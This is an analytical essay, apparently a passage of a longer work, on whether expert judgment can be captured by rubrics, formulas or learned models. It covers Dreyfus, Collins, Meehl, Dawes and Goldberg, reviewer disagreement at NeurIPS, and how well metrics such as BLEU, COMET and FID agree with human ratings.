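Whichever side is right, interviews will produce an incomplete rubric. The Dreyfus brothers also concluded that programs built from experts' rules could not rival the experts. They were writing around 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue combined rules for evaluating positions with a search through about 200 million positions a second. Kasparov certainly did not play that way, so the brothers may well have been right about human experts, but they wrongly assumed that a machine would need the human method to get results as good.

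### When people misreport their reasons

Much of the Dreyfus account rests on how expertise feels to the expert. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence that people are often wrong about what drives their own judgments. In one study, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked shoppers which was of the best quality. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. No shopper mentioned position when giving reasons, and almost all denied its influence when asked directly.

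Another study they reported bears more closely on rubrics. Students read a file on a woman applying for a job and rated her intelligence, her flexibility and how much they would like her, among other things. The researchers varied whether the file said that she was attractive, had excellent grades or had spilled coffee during an interview, and compared the groups to measure how much each fact changed the ratings. The students then said how much each fact had influenced them, and other people, who had not read the file, guessed how such facts would influence someone. The students' accounts closely matched these guesses but, except for the ratings of intelligence, were almost unrelated to the measured effects.

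Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their judgments by drawing on common beliefs about what makes a good reason. They suggested that intelligence was the exception because our culture has fairly clear rules about what counts as a sign of it. If doctors behave like these students, a rubric based on interviews will contain reasonable-sounding criteria that an outsider could have guessed, and may omit the factors that influence the doctors' judgments.

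The same evidence should make us less confident in judgments that nobody can explain. The shoppers sincerely reported a difference in quality that did not exist, while Lazarus and McCleary's subjects had learned something real about the syllables. Neither group could say what it was responding to. A judge's sense that "something is wrong here" might likewise come from long experience or from the layout of the page. To find out which, the hospital has to check such verdicts against later facts, for example by retesting stored samples with the old laboratory method.

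In *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*, Newell and Shanks (2014) objected that shoppers in the stockings study may have looked at the pairs from left to right and kept preferring the latest one. In that case, "it seemed better" correctly reported the immediate reason for the choice, and position affected it only indirectly. The objection is fair, but it weakens the study of the job applicant less. It is also uncertain how far either result applies to specialists in their own field, since the shoppers and students had no training in the judgments they made.

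### Collins's three kinds

Harry Collins, a sociologist who spent decades studying how physicists work, thought Polanyi had used one name for very different things. Collins wrote that Polanyi made tacit knowledge "seem more mysterious than it is", in a passage quoted in Knowledge Problem's *New Work on Tacit Knowledge*. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins insists on dividing it into three kinds, which he had set out in his book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010). The examples from the ward are invented.

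| Kind | Why it stays unsaid | Example on the ward | Could a machine acquire it, on Collins's view in 2010? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational | People could describe it, but nobody has made the effort | Staff know that weekend samples appear in Monday's figures | Yes, once somebody records it |
| Somatic | The body does it, and the person cannot say how | A nurse feels with her fingertips that a wound is swelling | Yes, though it may work differently |
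| Collective | It belongs to a society and changes with it | Staff know how bluntly a report may blame colleagues | Nobody knows how to bring this about |

Riding a bicycle involves two of these kinds of knowledge. Balancing takes somatic knowledge, and engineers can explain how it works and build machines that balance. Riding in traffic also takes collective knowledge, because a cyclist has to read other people's intentions and know who gives way to whom, which varies by place and over time. The *Introduction* to a work on tacit knowledge explains that Collins does not take the individual as his unit of analysis, since each person only shares in what the group knows. People acquire this knowledge by living in a society, and Collins could see no way to give it to a machine that does not live in one.

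The rules of language were one of Collins's main examples, and later evidence contradicts him on this point. Current language models write idiomatic sentences and adjust their tone to the reader, and they learned to do so mostly from text. Collins has partly changed his position. Baum's (2020) review, *Deep Learning and the Sociology of Human-Level Artificial Intelligence*, describes a 2019 book in which Collins argued that the success of deep learning did not mean human-level AI was close. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) calls the improvement in language handling startling and grants that systems could keep up with changing human knowledge by learning from the internet. He now objects that these systems have "no moral compass", because ChatGPT answered with fabrications as fluently as with facts.

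He has also argued that much of what a community knows never reaches the internet. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) compare how language models gather data with how people build scientific knowledge. They discuss gravitational-wave physicists who explained why they ignored a fringe paper. Collins and Thorne attribute such decisions largely to tacit knowledge that specialists build up by talking to one another, which a model trained only on the published literature would lack.

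A model trained on the specialists' decisions could still learn some of what they cannot put into words. Spangher and colleagues found that the advantage of trained models over stated criteria tended to be larger in fields where more people took part in the judgment (a correlation of 0.46). They see this as consistent with Collins's idea of collective knowledge. If the advantage does reflect collective knowledge, then machines have acquired part of that knowledge from records of what a community chose.

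### A body and a stake in the outcome

*Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1988) took neural networks more seriously than rule-based programs, because a network can learn a task without anyone having a theory of it, but argued that learning from examples also has a limit. A useful network must generalize to new cases, and its examples fit more than one way of doing so, as with the pupil who wrote 1004 after 1000. People tend to generalize in the same way, and the Dreyfuses thought this was because they have similar brains, bodies and concerns. A designer can build the right way of generalizing into a network for a single setting, but the network will not then adapt to others. The Dreyfuses concluded that a network learning from its own experience would have to share our "needs, desires, and emotions" and have a humanlike body that could come to harm.

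Stuart Dreyfus later argued that, beyond the stage of competence, learners improve only if success and failure matter to them. He cited Patricia Benner's research on student nurses, in which those who avoided emotional involvement stagnated. Involvement may have caused the others' progress, but nurses who were progressing may also have found it easier to get involved. To explain the effect, Dreyfus proposed that good and bad experiences strengthen successful ways of seeing a situation and weaken unsuccessful ones. Reinforcement learning does something similar with numerical rewards and, as far as anyone knows, without emotional involvement.

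In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith distinguished reckoning, the calculation that computers excel at, from judgment, which he described as deliberation grounded in ethical commitment and suited to the situation. In his account, someone who judges cares whether her picture of the world is true and takes responsibility for acting on it. Smith drew on John Haugeland, who had said that chess programs are good at reaching their goal but do not give a damn about winning.

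In the ward case, the doctor cared about the patients, and the table of monthly totals mattered to her only as evidence about them, so she had a reason to ask how the laboratory had produced the numbers. A system indifferent to the patients might consider only the table. This plausibly explains why she looked further, but it does not show that only someone who cares could have caught the mistake. A model that had seen enough reports with this kind of error might flag the date without caring about anyone. The hospital can test whether it does so reliably.

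### Learning without being told the rules

In 2014 the economist David Autor named an obstacle to automation "Polanyi's paradox". Programmers had to write out the steps of a task before a computer could do it, so the tasks that people understood only tacitly were the hardest to automate, which explained why computers took over bookkeeping long before they could tidy a hotel room. Autor thought machine learning might get around this obstacle, since a system could infer the unstated rules from examples. He was unsure how far it would go, and reported the worry that such systems might be right on average but miss the most important exceptions.

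Machine learning avoids the paradox because nobody has to state the rule. A training algorithm compares a network's outputs with the examples and adjusts its numerical weights to reduce the errors. Linguists have never written a complete grammar of English, yet language models almost always produce grammatical English. Strong Go players often choose moves by feel. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned the game from expert games and from playing against itself, and in 2016 it beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one.

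Like Polanyi's psychiatrist, a trained network has often learned from examples to make judgments without producing a list of criteria that a person could read. The Dreyfuses noted in 1988 that researchers could match a few units in a small network with familiar features but could not interpret most of them, and that a single new training example could change what some units detected.

Polanyi's account of teaching allows for this. He wrote that medical students struggle for weeks before they can see the true shapes in a lung X-ray, and that they have to discover for themselves what the teacher cannot tell them. He assumed that the learner was a person, but the argument does not depend on that. In 2017 researchers at Stanford trained a network called CheXNet on more than 100,000 chest X-rays labelled by disease. It matched radiologists' labels for pneumonia slightly better than the radiologists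 matched each other's.

The following year, Zech and colleagues showed how such a network can go wrong. They trained networks to detect pneumonia in X-rays from several hospital systems, and the networks often did worse on images from hospitals not included in the training data. The networks could also identify almost perfectly which hospital system an image came from. Because pneumonia was much more common in some hospitals than in others, a network could improve its predictions by recognizing the hospital, without getting better at detecting signs of pneumonia in the lung.

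So the reply refutes the claim that machines cannot learn unstated knowledge. It doesn't show that a particular model has learned that knowledge rather than a coincidental pattern in the examples. It also takes the judges' verdicts as the target for learning. If a report's layout sways doctors, as position swayed the shoppers, a model trained on their verdicts will learn the same bias.

### Who answers for the verdict

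If the hospital's preference model predicted the doctor's verdicts almost perfectly, the arguments about stakes and community would give little reason to doubt its predictions, but they would still be relevant to who should approve the report. Unlike a preference model, a doctor who approves a report that wrongly blames handwashing has to explain why she approved it and correct the mistake, and in a serious case she could lose her licence.

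A manager could be responsible for a metric without reading every report, just as somebody at a hospital is responsible for choosing and checking the thermometers it relies on. But she would need the power to overrule the metric and enough understanding of it to defend its results. Defending them is difficult when the model returns only a number.

Doctors also help set the standard that the metric is meant to match. If infection specialists decide that reports must separate changes in testing from changes in infection, they change what counts as a good report. They have the authority to do this because they belong to the profession and other people accept their role. A model can predict their decision or learn it afterwards, but at present no one would accept its output as setting the standard. The specialists' authority doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a profession can agree on a bad standard.

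Finally, people affected by a report may reasonably want its judge to be someone who shares their working life. The nurses accused of careless handwashing can ask the doctor why she accepted that explanation, tell her what the ward was like that month and expect her to reconsider. A model with a higher AUC would predict her verdict better, but it would not give them that hearing.

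## How far experts agree, and where formulas beat them

In wanting a hearing from the doctor, the nurses assume that her judgment is good. Sibley, McDowell and Polanyi mostly took the skilled judge's verdict as correct and asked whether anything else could reproduce it. Psychologists have instead compared experts' verdicts with later outcomes and with each other. Their results are the strongest reason to distrust a judgment that nobody can put into rules.

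### Clinicians against formulas

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of turning facts about a person into a forecast. A clinician studies the file and forms an impression, while a formula gives each fact a fixed weight and adds up the results. In the roughly 20 comparisons Meehl found, the formula was at least as accurate as the clinicians, although many psychologists had expected good clinicians to do better.

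In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled the later studies of human health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, clinicians did substantially better in 6% to 16%, and the two were about equal in the rest. More experienced clinicians fared no better against the formulas. Meehl put the result a little more strongly in a later preface, which Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He wrote that no more than 5% of 136 studies favoured the clinician.

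Meehl also described a case in which the clinician should do better than the formula. A formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, as he usually does, but you know that he has just broken his leg. Broken legs are too rare for anyone to include them in the formula. Similarly, the doctor who knows that the laboratory switched to a more sensitive test would be right to overrule a formula that used only the monthly totals. But people may also see exceptions where there are none. Grove and colleagues found that clinicians did relatively worse when the data included interviews, which might seem the best way to learn about real exceptions.

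### Equal weights

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, showed that the formula does not even need good weights. At the University of Oregon, an admissions committee's ratings of psychology applicants had a correlation of only 0.19 with the ratings that staff gave the same students later. A formula fitted to test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of each student's college reached 0.38 on new cases. Dawes then gave the three measures equal weight:

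score = z(test) + z(grades) + z(college)

Here z is how many standard deviations a student is above or below average, which puts the three measures on one scale. The formula's score correlated at 0.48 with the later ratings. The committee's figure is less reliable because it is based on only 23 of the 111 students. The committee had also admitted all of them, so the figure leaves out the applicants it rated lowest, who might have done badly.

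Equal weights can beat fitted weights because fitting picks up chance patterns in a small sample. Dawes estimated that fitted weights do better only once there are 15 or 20 cases for each measure. The exact weights also matter less than one might expect. If X and Y are uncorrelated and have the same variance, the scores X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80.

Dawes argued that experts are good at choosing what information to look at but poor at combining it. In one study he cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula based on the features the doctors had recorded did.

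This supports rubrics in which experts choose the criteria and score each one, and a formula adds up the scores. But Dawes attached the condition that more of each feature must point towards a better result, regardless of the other features. McDowell's cases, in which one consideration silences another, do not meet that condition.

### Formulas that outpredict the judges they copy

In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) asked whether a formula could improve on an expert without learning from any outcomes. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had each read 861 patients' scores on a personality questionnaire and rated how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a formula that predicted the psychologist's own ratings from the 11 questionnaire scores. The typical psychologist's ratings correlated 0.28 with the patients' actual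 diagnoses, and the predictions of the formula fitted to those ratings correlated 0.31.

An equation explains how a copy can be better than the original:

r(judge) = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

r(copy) = G·Rₑ

Rₑ is how well the best formula predicts the diagnoses, and Rₛ is how well the copy predicts the judge's ratings. G is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. C is the correlation between what each formula leaves unexplained, so it measures whether the judge is right about something the copy misses.

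For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, Rₑ 0.46, Rₛ 0.77 and C 0.08. The copy's accuracy is 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31. The psychologist loses about 0.07 of this by departing from his own formula, and the second term restores a little over half of the loss. The psychologists did notice something real that the formula missed, but this raised their accuracy by less than their inconsistency lowered it. Goldberg attributed the inconsistency to boredom, fatigue, illness and distraction.

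Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists raised the correlation to 0.35, and a formula that copied the average reached only 0.33. Averaging cancels much of the inconsistency and keeps whatever the psychologists noticed, but it requires 29 psychologists to read every file.

Dawes and a colleague then tested whether these copies had captured the judges' skill. They built formulas with random weights, choosing in advance only whether each measure raised or lowered the prediction. The table gives the average correlation with the true outcome.

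| Prediction task | Judges | Copies of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Grades, predicted by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Grades, predicted by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later staff ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Random weights did about as well as the copies, or better. The judges' particular weights therefore added little, and the copies probably did well because they applied roughly sensible weights consistently.

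A preference model trained on the doctor's verdicts might likewise be right about infections more often than she is, because fatigue doesn't affect it. But developers usually validate such a model by checking how often it matches her verdicts, so they would count it as an error whenever the model avoided one of her mistakes.

### When intuition earns trust

Daniel Kahneman had long documented errors of judgment, and Gary Klein had studied experts, such as fire commanders, who make good decisions without comparing options. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. First, the environment must be regular enough for the available cues to predict what will happen. Second, the expert must have been able to learn those regularities through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. They did not treat an expert's confidence as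 evidence that the intuition is sound, because people can feel just as sure when neither condition holds.

By this standard, the infection-control doctor's suspicion deserves some trust. Laboratory changes affect case counts in regular ways, and she often learns within weeks whether a suspected outbreak was real. Someone who rates the originality of research ideas may wait years to find out which ones led to useful results, and may never hear about those she rejected. Even daily practice doesn't guarantee useful feedback, and experienced software developers have misjudged whether AI tools were making them faster.

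The studies that Meehl started compared experts and formulas against an outcome, such as a diagnosis, a grade or a date of death, so they could show that formulas did better. Some AI output can also be checked against an outcome. A forecast turns out true or false, and retesting stored samples could show whether infections really rose on the ward. But no later event will show whether the report was tactful or whether a summary left out the right things. In such cases, nobody can show that a formula judges better than the expert, or that the expert judges well.

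Goldberg intended his method for situations with no known outcome, but he had to test it where outcomes were known and assume the result would carry over. That is plausible for inconsistency, which does harm in either setting, but less certain where "accurate" has no agreed meaning. Researchers can still measure whether experts agree with each other and with themselves in those cases.

### How often experts agree

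NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice sent a sample of papers to two independent committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the 2021 experiment, in which the committees did not know about the duplication. The two committees disagreed about whether to accept 23% of 882 papers. Committees accepting papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on 35%, so kappa is about 0.34. One committee rejected just over half of the papers that the other accepted. They agreed even less on which papers to highlight. One chose 29 and the other chose 25, with only three papers on both lists.

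The 2014 experiment had given nearly the same result, with different decisions on 43 of 166 papers, although submissions had grown more than fivefold by 2021. The 2021 figures may be slightly inaccurate because some authors focused on answering the more favorable set of reviews.

*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) compared reviewers' 2014 scores with citations seven years later. The scores had no significant correlation with citations among accepted papers (0.05), but the correlation was 0.22 among rejected papers that had appeared elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that reviewers were good at identifying weak papers but bad at identifying strong ones. The comparison is a little unfair to the reviewers, since accepted papers have a narrow range of scores and citations measure attention as well as quality.

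A detailed written standard does not ensure agreement. *Does Peer Review Work?* (2017), by Stanford law professor Daniel Ho, describes an experiment he ran with the health department of Seattle and King County. Pairs of food-safety inspectors visited the same businesses together and separately recorded violations of the health code. They disagreed 60% of the time. The code works like a long rubric, and inspectors apply it for a living, but they still had to judge which conditions counted as violations. Inspections appeared to become more consistent when the inspectors discussed their differences and the department wrote guidance on the hard items.

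In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to make a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, reproduce the scores that each of nine experts gave to business proposals. They used model editing, which changes selected weights, and supplied either the expert's professional background alone or the background plus the expert's stated criteria. Adding the criteria lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts and raised it for one.

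Lin and colleagues suggest that part of the experts' judgment is tacit. They also note that the experts wrote down their criteria after scoring the proposals, so the criteria may be rationalizations of the kind Nisbett and Wilson described. A third possibility is that a small, old model makes poor use of extra text. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, and a current model might well benefit from the same criteria.

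About three months later, the experts scored some of the proposals again. They gave the same score in 37.5% of cases and changed it by one point in the rest. Lin and colleagues do not give the number of cases, and the percentages could come from as few as eight, so this is weak evidence about how much experts' scores change over time. Software maintainers have likewise turned down code that their own projects had previously merged.

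### Noise and legitimate difference

It would be wrong to treat all this disagreement as error. Cortes and Lawrence split each reviewer's score into three parts:

score = paper's shared quality + reviewer's general harshness or leniency + reviewer's particular opinion of this paper

The variances of the three parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After they corrected for harshness, about half of the remaining variation was specific to one reviewer's view of one paper, which they call subjective. This half mixes a reviewer's convictions with careless reading and moods, and one score per reviewer isn't enough to separate them. Asking the same person again after three months, as Lin and colleagues did, helps because convictions should be more likely than moods to last that long.

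The NeurIPS organizers showed senior reviewers both sets of reviews for papers on which the committees had split, and received feedback on 99 of the 203. In 48% of the responses, the reviewer said that the paper was borderline and that there was no real disagreement. In 45% the reviewer stood by the original decision, and in 7% thought the other committee was right. In written comments, reviewers described some cases in which experts valued a contribution differently, and others in which one committee had found a wrong proof or close earlier work that the other had missed.

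Averaging more opinions helps with a borderline paper, but if one committee has found a wrong proof, its verdict should prevail even if nine other reviewers missed the mistake. When people value different things, an average may match nobody's view. The hospital would learn very little from the mean of the ward manager's score and the doctor's, and a metric trained on that mean would fit preferences that neither of them holds.

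Dawes describes a dispute in Denver that became easier to settle once people separated questions of value from questions of fact. The police wanted new bullets, and civil liberties groups objected that the new bullets would cause worse injuries. Each side brought its own ballistics experts. Two researchers asked the policymakers which qualities they wanted in a bullet and had ballistics experts rate the bullets on each one. The policymakers could not agree on how to weight the qualities, so the researchers weighted them equally. They found a bullet that was better at stopping an attacker and less likely to cause injury than the one in use, and all sides accepted it. The equal weights were a compromise about values, so data on bullets could not have shown that they were correct.

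### The ceiling that noise puts on a metric

Because reviewers' scores are noisy, even a perfect metric would match them imperfectly. Jiang and Ng's *Get detailed AI feedback on your research paper (free!)* describes a tool that scores papers submitted to ICLR, another machine learning conference. The tool's method resembles Dawes's, with a language model in place of the expert. The model rates a paper on seven qualities, and a formula fitted to 150 papers combines the ratings. On 147 other papers, the correlation was 0.41 between two human reviewers and 0.42 between the tool and one reviewer.

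To find the highest correlation that a metric could reach, suppose each reviewer's score is the paper's quality q plus an error e:

y₁ = q + e₁ and y₂ = q + e₂

If the errors are unrelated to quality and to each other, the two scores have only q in common. Their correlation is therefore the share of the variance that comes from quality:

r = var(q) / (var(q) + var(e)) = 0.41

A perfect metric would return q itself. Its correlation with one reviewer would be

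var(q) / √(var(q) × (var(q) + var(e))) = √r = √0.41 ≈ 0.64

A metric with no error would still score only 0.64, which a developer might take to mean that it misses most of what reviewers care about. Comparing the metric with the average of several reviewers raises the ceiling. For k reviewers, the ceiling is √(kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)), which gives 0.82 for three and 0.93 for ten.

The same reasoning applies to the tool's correlation of 0.42. If its errors are also unrelated to the reviewers' errors, its correlation with q is 0.42 / 0.64, or about 0.66, compared with 0.64 for a single reviewer. Jiang and Ng say that the tool is approaching human-level performance, which is fair if the standard is one ICLR reviewer. Both correlations with quality are well short of perfect, and with 147 papers each could easily be off by 0.08.

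The calculation depends on several assumptions:

1. Reviewers are all estimating the same underlying quality, and their errors have the same variance.
2. One reviewer's errors are unrelated to another's, and to the paper's quality.
3. The metric follows the shared quality and knows nothing about the individual reviewer's tastes.
4. The correlation is an ordinary (Pearson) one. Jiang and Ng used Spearman's version, which compares ranks, so 0.64 is approximate.

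The second assumption often fails. If all reviewers are impressed by long reference lists, that bias becomes part of q, and a metric that counts references will look good. Cortes and Lawrence use a similar example to explain that consistent decisions can still be wrong. Reviewers who discuss a paper may also come to share errors. The fitted variances for the 2014 data imply a correlation of about 0.50 between two reviewers' corrected scores. If reviewers' errors were independent, the averages of two groups of three should then have a correlation of 0.75. The observed correlation between committee averages was only 0.55, so the model is too simple for that conference.

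The third assumption fails for a preference model trained on one person's judgments. If the doctor consistently prefers blunt reports, a model can learn this and exceed the ceiling set by her agreement with colleagues. Its limit would then be how consistently she judges the same report on different days.

### What a single correlation can hide

When people disagree a lot, a machine can easily match them as well as they match each other. Suppose two doctors give yes-or-no verdicts on 100 difficult reports and agree on only 40. Flipping a coin for each report will match each doctor on about 50. The coin always matches one doctor when the two differ, so it appears to beat the human standard without using any information about the reports.

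Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Correlation*, found a milder version of this in real data. They used MNLI, a set of sentence pairs for which five people each judged whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They had a language model, Claude 3 Sonnet, judge each pair 20 times and took its most common answer. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but also handles more than two raters.

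| Questions | Agreement among people | Agreement of the model with the human majority |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agreed (58%) | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| At most three of the five agreed (16%) | 0.04 | 0.37 |

On the questions that all five people answered the same way, the model gave a different answer 11% of the time, even though the first row suggests that it is as good as a person. Disagreements on these questions are the most likely to be the model's mistakes. The gap between 1.00 and 0.83 unfairly favors people, because the way Elangovan and colleagues selected the questions guaranteed the human figure of 1.00. The last row favors the model instead, because a majority is steadier than the individuals in it.

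The model dates from 2024, and a current one would probably make fewer such mistakes. But the problem with the statistic would remain, because pooling clear cases with contested ones causes it. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting agreement separately for items people were certain about and items they were divided on. For matters of perception, such as how readable a text is, they also propose comparing the whole spread of human ratings with the machine's.

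The hospital could first test an LLM judge on reports that every infection specialist would reject. The judge might match the specialists on close calls about wording, where they often disagree with each other, and still approve reports that don't account for a change of laboratory test. If such reports were rare, these mistakes would barely lower its overall agreement with the specialists.

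## Scoring by similarity to a reference answer

A reference-based metric needs an expert only once, to write the reference. Translation researchers have relied on such metrics since 2002 and have regularly checked the scores against human judgments, so translation offers the longest record of how well the method works.

### How BLEU counts matches

Papineni and colleagues introduced BLEU in 2002. Suppose the reference is "the cat is on the mat" and a system outputs "the cat is not on the mat". Using sequences of one and two words, the calculation goes as follows:

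1. Six of the output's seven words also occur in the reference, so the one-word precision p₁ is 6/7.
2. Four of its six word pairs occur there ("the cat", "cat is", "on the" and "the mat"), so p₂ is 4/6.
3. The geometric mean of the two is √(6/7 × 4/6) = 0.76.
4. BLEU lowers the score if the output is shorter than the reference. This output is longer, so it keeps its 0.76.

In general, for sequences of up to N words:

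BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise

Here c is the length of the output and r is the length of the reference. The brevity penalty, BP, lowers the score of outputs that are shorter than the reference. The output "the cat" has perfect precision, but its score is multiplied by e^(1 − 6/2), or 0.14. BLEU also clips the counts, so a word counts only as many times as it occurs in the reference. Clipping lowers the one-word precision of "the the the the the the" from 6/6 to 2/6, because the reference contains "the" only twice.

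The paraphrase "a feline rests on the rug" is a fair description of the same scene. Only two of its six words and one of its five pairs of adjacent words match the reference, so it scores √(2/6 × 1/5) = 0.26, about a third of the false sentence's score.

Standard BLEU uses sequences of up to four words, so both sentences score zero because neither shares a four-word sequence with the reference. Researchers therefore usually add up the matches over a whole test set before calculating the score. This removes the zeros and lets accidental mismatches average out, but a system that paraphrases freely will still lose points throughout the test set.

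### From matching words to predicting ratings

ROUGE, which Lin introduced in 2004 for summaries, puts more weight on recall, or how much of the reference reappears in the output. One version, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between. "The cat is not on the mat" contains the entire reference in order, so its recall is 1 and its precision is 6/7, for a combined score of 0.92. The paraphrase scores 0.33. Another metric, chrF, compares short sequences of characters, so "translate" and "translated" mostly match.

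BERTScore pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text, so "feline" can earn credit for matching "cat". This raises the paraphrase's score, but it may not lower the false sentence's score much, because every word in that sentence except "not" has an exact match.

The learned metric COMET-22 takes the source sentence, the translation and the reference, and predicts the score that a human rater would give. It was trained mainly on ratings collected in translation competitions between 2017 and 2019. A related metric, COMETKiwi, does not use a reference. In principle, such metrics can learn that a stray "not" matters more than an unusual synonym, because the raters penalized it more.

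### Comparing sets of images

For images, a single reference makes even less sense. A request for a photograph of a dog has countless good answers, and no two need share a pixel. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel and colleagues introduced in 2017, instead compares a whole set of generated images with a whole set of real ones. A network called Inception, trained to classify photographs, turns each image into 2,048 numbers. For each set, a program then calculates the mean μ of these numbers and their covariance matrix Σ, which describes how they vary together. With r for real and g for generated:

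FID = ‖μᵣ − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(ΣᵣΣ_g)^½)

Tr is the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. A lower FID is better. If each image produced only one number, FID would be the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. For example, if real images had a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and generated images had a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1, the FID would be 1 + 1 = 2. So a generator can score badly because its images look unlike photographs or because they vary too little.

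*Exposing Flaws of Generative Model Evaluation Metrics and Their Unfair Treatment of Diffusion Models* (Stein et al., 2023) measured how realistic people found generated images and compared the results with 17 metrics. No metric correlated strongly with these judgments. Diffusion models were then the leading type of image generator, and people found their images the most realistic, but FID did not reflect this. Differences in the variety of the images did not explain the mismatch. One cause was FID's Inception network, which Stein and colleagues recommended replacing with a newer one.

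### Two decades of testing on translation

How good a metric looks can depend on the human judgments that researchers compare it with. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag and colleagues asked professional translators to re-evaluate leading systems from the 2020 round of WMT, the annual translation competition, in two language pairs. WMT had relied on crowd workers who scored translations directly. The professionals saw the full documents and marked individual errors, which a formula converted into a score. In the usual scheme, a minor error counts for one point and a major error for five.

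The professionals ranked the systems in a substantially different order from the crowd workers and clearly preferred human translations to machine ones. Metrics that used pretrained embeddings, as BERTScore does, could agree with the professionals more closely than the crowd workers did. Judging such a metric against the crowd's scores would therefore have made it look worse than it was.

The choice of systems can also make a metric look more reliable than it is. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn showed in *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) that unusually bad systems often inflated the correlation between metric and human scores. Suppose four good systems have human scores of 80, 81, 82 and 83 and metric scores of 31, 33, 30 and 32. The correlation is zero. Adding one broken system with a human score of 40 and a metric score of 10 raises it to 0.99, even though the metric still doesn't help anyone choose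 among the four good systems.

The same thing happens with single translations. In *In the Blind*, Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026) scored about 80,000 candidate translations with three learned metrics that use no reference. The metrics correlated with one another at 0.79 to 0.87, mostly because they all separated usable translations from broken ones. The researchers also examined only the translation that people had rated best for each of 1,409 paragraphs from WMT's 2025 round. On these, the correlation with human scores was 0.50 for MetricX-24, but only 0.17 for xCOMET and 0.07 for a version of COMETKiwi.

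The next table shows how well metrics agreed with human annotators in the last two rounds of WMT. The 2025 figures are from Lavie and colleagues, and *Hy-MT3* reproduces the 2026 figures. In the columns for ranking systems, 1 is perfect and about 0.5 means the metric gives no useful information. In 2025, a control metric that used only the source text scored 0.51. The two single-segment columns use different statistics, so they are not comparable with each other.

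| Metric | Ranking systems, 2025 | Single segments, 2025 | Ranking systems, 2026 | Single segments, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF (characters) | 0.789 | 0.554 | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| spBLEU (BLEU on word pieces) | 0.784 | 0.551 | 0.885 | 0.566 |
| BERTScore (embeddings) | 0.770 | 0.553 | 0.858 | 0.496 |
| COMET-22 (learned) | 0.709 | 0.539 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| COMETKiwi-22 (learned, no reference) | 0.526 | 0.484 | 0.724 | 0.426 |
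| LLM judge, no reference (GPT-4.1 in 2025, Gemini 3.6 Flash in 2026) | 0.849 | 0.489 | 0.924 | 0.736 |

Learned metrics had outperformed word matching for several years, but COMET-22 ranked systems less accurately in both rounds than chrF, which only counts matching character sequences. COMET-22's age does not fully explain this, because MetricX-25, a language model with 12 billion parameters trained on human ratings from 2015 to 2023, did slightly worse than BLEU on both systems and segments in 2025. Lavie and colleagues point out that the 2025 texts were longer and deliberately harder than before, and covered a wider variety of languages.

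Developers have also learned to exploit these metrics. A translation system can generate many candidates and submit the one that a learned metric scores highest, and the metric will then overrate that system. WMT's organizers warned of this in the *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), which used automatic metrics, and said that the human ranking would replace it. Lavie and colleagues recalculated the 2025 results on a subset of systems to account for such tuning. COMET-22's figure rose from 0.709 to 0.770, level with BLEU's, which barely changed. So tuning probably explains much of COMET-22's deficit, though even after this adjustment the learned metric was no better than BLEU at ranking systems.

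LLM judges have narrowed the gap with people much further. A reference still helped them in 2025, when TASER, a metric built on OpenAI's o3 model, scored 0.549 on single segments with one and 0.499 without. By 2026 the top-ranked judges did not use references. Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues found in *CompactQE* that even open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters ranked systems more accurately than traditional neural metrics.

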